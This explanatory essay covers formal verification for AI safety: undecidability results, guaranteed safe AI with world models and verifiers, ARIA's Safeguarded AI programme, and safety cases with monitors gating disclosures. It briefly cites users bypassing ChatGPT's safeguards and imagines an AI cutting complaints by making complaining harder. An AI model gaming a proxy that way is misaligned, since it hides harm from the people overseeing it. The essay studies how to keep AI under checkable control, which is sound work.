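In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice proved that no single procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. "Behaviour" means which outputs the program gives for which inputs, and a property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. "Never discloses a record without consent" is such a property. The theorem doesn't apply to properties of the code itself, such as having fewer than 1,000 lines, which a computer can check by counting.

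*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) explains why no verifier can judge every program correctly, using a program built to defeat the verifier. Suppose a verifier could always tell whether a program ever discloses a record without consent. Someone could then write a program that runs the verifier on its own code, discloses a record without consent if the verifier returns "never discloses", and does nothing if it returns "discloses". The verifier is wrong either way, so no such verifier can exist.

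Much verification is still possible. The impossibility result rules out a verifier that handles every program, always answers and is never wrong. A verifier that sometimes answers "don't know" can be right whenever it gives a definite answer, and some programs are easy to judge. For example, a program that has no way to send anything never discloses a record.

*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* concludes from theorems by Alan Turing and Kurt Gödel that sufficiently powerful AI models will behave unpredictably. That is true of some aspects of their behaviour but not all. A program that can run any other program will still provably never send an email if it has no access to email. Using a different formalism, Fox (2024) finds in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that Rice's theorem cannot in general settle whether a procedure could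 detect traits such as being moral, but Fox does not supply such a procedure.

### A dilemma no algorithm can always solve

*Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) applies this kind of mathematics to a variant of the trolley problem. An engineer with a villainous past has written the software for a railway switch, and on some inputs it might send a trolley onto a track where people are working. A robot that can read all the code must keep the engineer in custody if the code is dangerous and release her if it is not. The code determines which choice is right, but no algorithm can make the right choice in every case.

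This is true even if the engineer guarantees that her software always finishes quickly. For any program B with a fixed input, she could write switch software that receives a signal n bits long, runs B for n steps, and endangers the workers only if B has stopped by then. The software always finishes because it runs B for a limited time, but a dangerous signal exists exactly when B eventually stops. A robot that could always judge the switch software could therefore always tell whether a program stops, which Turing proved impossible.

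Englert and colleagues acknowledge that the situation is artificial and that such cases may be rare. They do not say whether a human guard would do better. They also worry that governments could misuse the theorem to excuse an autonomous weapon's crimes as unavoidable.

Their remedy is to require manufacturers to supply a specification, the software, and a proof that a computer can check. The robot would then have the routine task of checking a proof instead of judging arbitrary code. The switch would stay out of service until the engineer supplied a proof. Some safe software would never enter service because nobody could find a proof, but keeping a railway switch out of service is easier to accept than keeping an engineer in custody.

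### Building only what can be proved

Melo and colleagues recommend the same approach for AI. Developers would build systems from components with proven properties and combine them in ways that preserve those properties, rather than try to verify arbitrary trained systems. In one design, a judge function checks each output of a neural network and replaces any that fails with a default output that passes. Every final output therefore passes the check, whatever the network does. Melo and colleagues assume that the judge function already exists, and they acknowledge that writing it would be the main difficulty in practice.

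They also require the system to stop after a finite number of steps, because an agent that runs forever may never produce an output to judge. They argue that this makes alignment decidable. That is true if inputs have a maximum length, since a computer could in principle try them all, but not if inputs can be any length. In the railway example, the switch software always stops, yet no algorithm can always decide whether it is safe. Trying every input is also rarely practical. Melo and colleagues suggest about 2⁸⁰ as a tractable limit, but a million computers each checking a billion cases a second would need 38 years to check that many.

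Small sets of explicit rules are much easier to verify. *Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* (2026) tested verification on 832 synthetic clinical rule sets and state machines, of which 612 violated a safety property. A verifier based on Z3 found every violation, with no false alarms, in an average of 3 milliseconds per item. Testing each item on 1,000 random inputs or sequences of events missed 43 violations. Many of these appeared only after a particular sequence of visits, such as one that closed a patient's request for social support before anyone had dealt with it. A leading language model also found all 612, but it did not prove its verdicts on the safe rule sets.

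Building only provable systems limits what those systems can do. The clinical rules take only numbers and fixed categories, so they can't process a patient's own description of a symptom. A judge that accepts only provably harmless replies will reject many good ones. Developers also lose some freedom to change a system after verifying it.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) uses Rice's theorem to show that no algorithm can always tell whether a safe self-modifying system will still be safe after its next modification. It concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting safety certificate, and that such a system is no longer general.

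This conclusion is too strong. A system could accept a modification only if there is a proof that the new version is safe and will apply the same test to later modifications. Its behaviour could then keep changing while every version was safe. This method, called proof-carrying code, would miss some safe improvements, and Gumbau Mezquita counts it among the sacrifices that safety requires. The size of the sacrifice depends on the property being proved. For example, "every tool call passes through the gate" would remain true after most useful changes to a language model, because the gate is a separate program.

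### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose the most ambitious plan for system-wide guarantees. They argue that testing cannot justify enough confidence in powerful AI. For example, ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation, but users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release.

A guaranteed safe AI system has three components besides the AI. The world model describes how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces auditable evidence that the AI satisfies the specification according to the world model. This evidence may be a proof that violations never happen or an upper limit on their probability.

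The verifier needs a world model because harm depends on what happens after the AI produces an output. Dalrymple and colleagues expect a readable world model to be easier to build than a readable AI in some domains. The rules of chess, for instance, are much simpler than a strategy for playing it well.

They grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
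|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions are implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Learned black-box simulator | Human judges' intuitions | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Learned generator of causal models, tested against human-made ones | Natural language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standard tests |
| 3 | Causal models fully audited by experts | Handwritten rules for limited properties | Randomized tests based on a template |
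| 4 | Models proved to be sound abstractions of physics | Logical rules that use neural networks for some concepts | Automated search for failures, using inputs and outputs |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Rules composed by AI from parts that people have audited | The same search, also using internal states |
| 6 | | Handwritten rules for comprehensive properties | Search that would eventually cover every input |
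| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
| 9 | | | Proven upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to check |

Strong guarantees require a verifier at level 8 or above. Many of the proofs in earlier sections reach verifier level 9 but use level 3 specifications, so they rigorously establish only limited properties. For example, a robot that provably never enters the cell with the stairs may still collide with someone in the corridor.

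Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who both contributed to the proposal, had made the stronger claim in 2023 that provably safe systems are the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, Tegmark and Omohundro's plan starts with hardware, because attackers have broken into verified software by exploiting physical weaknesses in the chips that ran it. Simple sensors, memory and processors would come with physics-based proofs that they meet their specifications, and engineers would combine them into larger verified systems. Ordinary verifiable code would replace neural networks in important places, and AI could write that code or extract it from trained networks.

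Showing that this is the only path would require showing that every alternative fails, which is much harder than showing that one approach is promising. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend a portfolio that includes testing and interpretability. They say guarantees might also come from extracting a readable strategy from a trained network and verifying that strategy directly.

### The dispute over world models

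The most serious objection to guaranteed safe AI is that nobody has an adequate model of human bodies, minds or societies. The difficulty depends on what the guarantee is supposed to cover. Consider two specifications for a machine that makes DNA:

- It never makes a sequence on a given list.
- It never makes a sequence that could be used to produce a pathogen.

The first is about the machine and its software, but the second requires a model of how molecular structure relates to disease. Even perfect knowledge of physics would not be enough, as Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge, because whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that the laws of physics do not determine.

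Part of their reply is to start with bounded domains. A DNA synthesizer that provably refuses to make sequences on a list of dangerous ones would be useful, and so would a computer that provably admits only users with the right credentials. These are good engineering goals, but they don't answer the objection to the larger ambition, because someone could still order a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list.

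Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model can specify a set of possible human behaviours instead of predicting what each person will do, and that the verifier can require safety for all of them. A larger set makes the assumption safer but restricts the system more. For example, a self-driving car that allowed for any pedestrian to step into the road at any moment would have to drive very slowly past every busy pavement.

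Another reply is that guarantees can be probabilistic. Suppose a system provably satisfies its specification according to the world model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The probability that the system satisfies the specification for n real steps is then at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If the model of the clinic were wrong for at most one request in a million, the formula would guarantee at least a 99% chance of no violations in a day with 10,000 requests, but only 2.6% over a year of such days. The true probability for the year could be much higher, since not every modelling error causes a violation. Someone also has to justify the value of ε, and errors that nobody has thought of are the hardest to include.

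Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't follow, because an attacker needs only one plan that works, while a verifier has to account for everything that might go wrong. The AI's knowledge of the world might also be spread across billions of weights, in a form no person could audit.

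Learning the world model from data could reduce the work. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn to predict their surroundings while building a simpler symbolic model for a verifier to analyse. It cites research in which the error introduced by the simplification can be measured. However, in the survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), Yu warns that accurate predictions alone do not make a system safe. Mistakes in observation, memory, planning or execution can still lead to unsafe decisions. A world model that is accurate on average may also wrongly predict good results in some situations, leading a planner to seek them out.

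Even a good model will sometimes predict a real system's behaviour wrongly, so Dalrymple and colleagues recommend checking its predictions during use and switching to a trustworthy backup when they fail. The backup needs its own safety argument because shutting down can be dangerous, as it would be for a car on a motorway. They add that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Making assumptions explicit is useful, but it doesn't make them more likely to be true.

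Defining harm is a separate problem. Whether a chatbot's advice harms someone depends on facts about that person and what they do next. A rule against advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful would remove the need to predict the outcome, but would require a reliable way to read beliefs from a neural network. Engineers can use a measurable substitute for harm, such as the number of complaints. But an AI that optimizes for fewer complaints may achieve this without reducing harm, for example by making it harder to complain.

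### What became of Safeguarded AI

Safeguarded AI is a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), and Dalrymple was its first director. In the programme's May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, its current director, Nora Ammann, explains how its aims have changed. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind a verifying "gatekeeper".

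In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple wrote that the programme had cancelled its plan to fund a dedicated machine-learning team because he expected rapidly improving general-purpose AI to gain many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the team's £18 million to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. It later dropped a planned second round of projects on cyber-physical systems, which combine software with physical equipment, in favour of cybersecurity. Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient.

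According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme is funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. In earlier work on pharmaceutical supply chains, a team interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models of the processes they described. The team is now working with companies to develop products. A further call for proposals opened on 4 September 2026, and the programme is due to end in late 2027.

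ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress and the prospects for international agreement, not to a discovery that world models are impossible. But the new focus avoids much of the dispute. Software follows exact rules, and proving that a program handles every message correctly does not require a model of society. Success in cybersecurity would therefore provide little evidence that a gatekeeper could predict the social effects of an AI's advice.

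### Cheaper proofs

In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues wrote that proofs about software required a great deal of highly specialized labour, and hoped that AI would take over much of it. This is a reasonable job for an AI because people need to trust only the proof checker, which may need just a few hundred lines of code. Language models already write proofs about small rulebooks, as in Tether.

It is too early to say that AI has removed the cost barrier for larger systems. ARIA presents its eight projects as a test of whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware. Ammann writes that existing proof tools were designed for people and need to be rebuilt for use by large numbers of AI agents. She also warns that directly proving some properties may be intractable, such as that a neural network controlling a power grid keeps the grid stable. One alternative is to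 train a second network as a certificate, a mathematical object that is hard to find but much easier to check.

Even if proofs took no effort to produce, someone would still have to write the specification. *Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* uses an example from medical guidance for severe high blood pressure in pregnancy. A patient needs urgent treatment if a sustained systolic reading is at least 160 or a diastolic reading is at least 110. The researchers deliberately replaced "or" with "and". The verifier returned the case of a patient with only one severe reading, whom the faulty rule would leave untreated.

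The verifier could find this error only because the safety property did not contain the same "and". A faster prover would not have made the property more likely to be right. Ammann similarly argues that as proof search scales up, trust becomes concentrated in the specifications and assumptions, which people must audit carefully.

### Disagreement about the rules

Auditors can compare the blood pressure rule with published guidance, but many ethical rules have no agreed source. Suppose a patient refused to let her clinic share her records, and she is now unconscious in a hospital that needs them to save her life. One clinic's rules might put her refusal first, while another clinic's might put her survival first. Each clinic could prove that its assistant follows its rules, although the first assistant would withhold the records and the second would send them.

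This need not be a fatal defect in the idea of proving that a system is ethical, because systems without formal rules also embody contested choices. A language model trained on people's ratings will favour either the patient's refusal or her survival, and the people affected may not find out which until a case arises. The word "proved" may, however, give a contested choice more authority than it deserves.

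Dalrymple and colleagues therefore consider explicit rules an advantage for democratic oversight. Regulators and the public can inspect a specification, challenge its assumptions and demand changes. Parties that distrust each other can also check whether a system meets rules they have agreed on, much as countries verify compliance with nuclear treaties. These benefits depend on publishing the rules in a form that people can understand, since a patient, for example, is unlikely to object to an unfair rule written in temporal logic.

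Publishing a rule also doesn't settle who should choose it. Dalrymple and colleagues say that collective deliberation should ideally determine what levels of risk are acceptable to society. Ammann's programme includes research on how affected groups could deliberate about specifications and on bargaining methods for combining their preferences. Such methods could produce a decision that people accept as fair even if they disagree with it. But people may also disagree about the method, such as whether patients should have more say than doctors.

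### Proofs in a safety case

Since a proof covers only part of what makes a system safe, engineers often place it in a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. A safety case for the clinic's assistant might include these claims:

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The formal rules match the clinic's policy | Managers and patients review difficult cases | A kind of case that nobody considered |
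| The monitor blocks every disclosure that the rules forbid, given its inputs | Formal proof | A difference between the proved version and the installed one |
| Every disclosure passes through the monitor | Inspection and attempts to bypass it | A new tool that someone connects directly |
| The classifier rarely reports consent by mistake | Tests on messages whose meaning patients have confirmed | New patients who express themselves differently |

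Robotics projects already combine evidence in this way. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes an underwater vehicle that inspects pipes and cables. Its engineers broke the mission into smaller claims, using diagrams that connect each claim to its evidence. They verified parts of the control system and the networks that interpret sonar images, and used simulation to validate their models. For a drone that inspects mines, another team combined a hazard analysis with laboratory experiments and simulations. One goal was to show that the drone could retrace its path and land safely after losing its signal.

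A safety case also has to show that its evidence applies to the system in use. Ammann notes that a regulator who did not produce a proof needs a good reason to believe that it applies to the product in question. Otherwise, a company could verify one version of its software and sell another.

Combining several safeguards can make a safety case much stronger, but only if they fail independently. Suppose the clinic adds a second consent classifier and discloses a record only if both report consent. If each wrongly reports consent in 1% of the 200 daily requests that lack it, and their errors are independent, they will both misread the same request about once every 50 days. If they always misread the same requests, there will still be two violations a day. A proof that the monitor requires both approvals is valid either way, so the clinic has to test the classifiers together to find out how much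 protection the second one adds.
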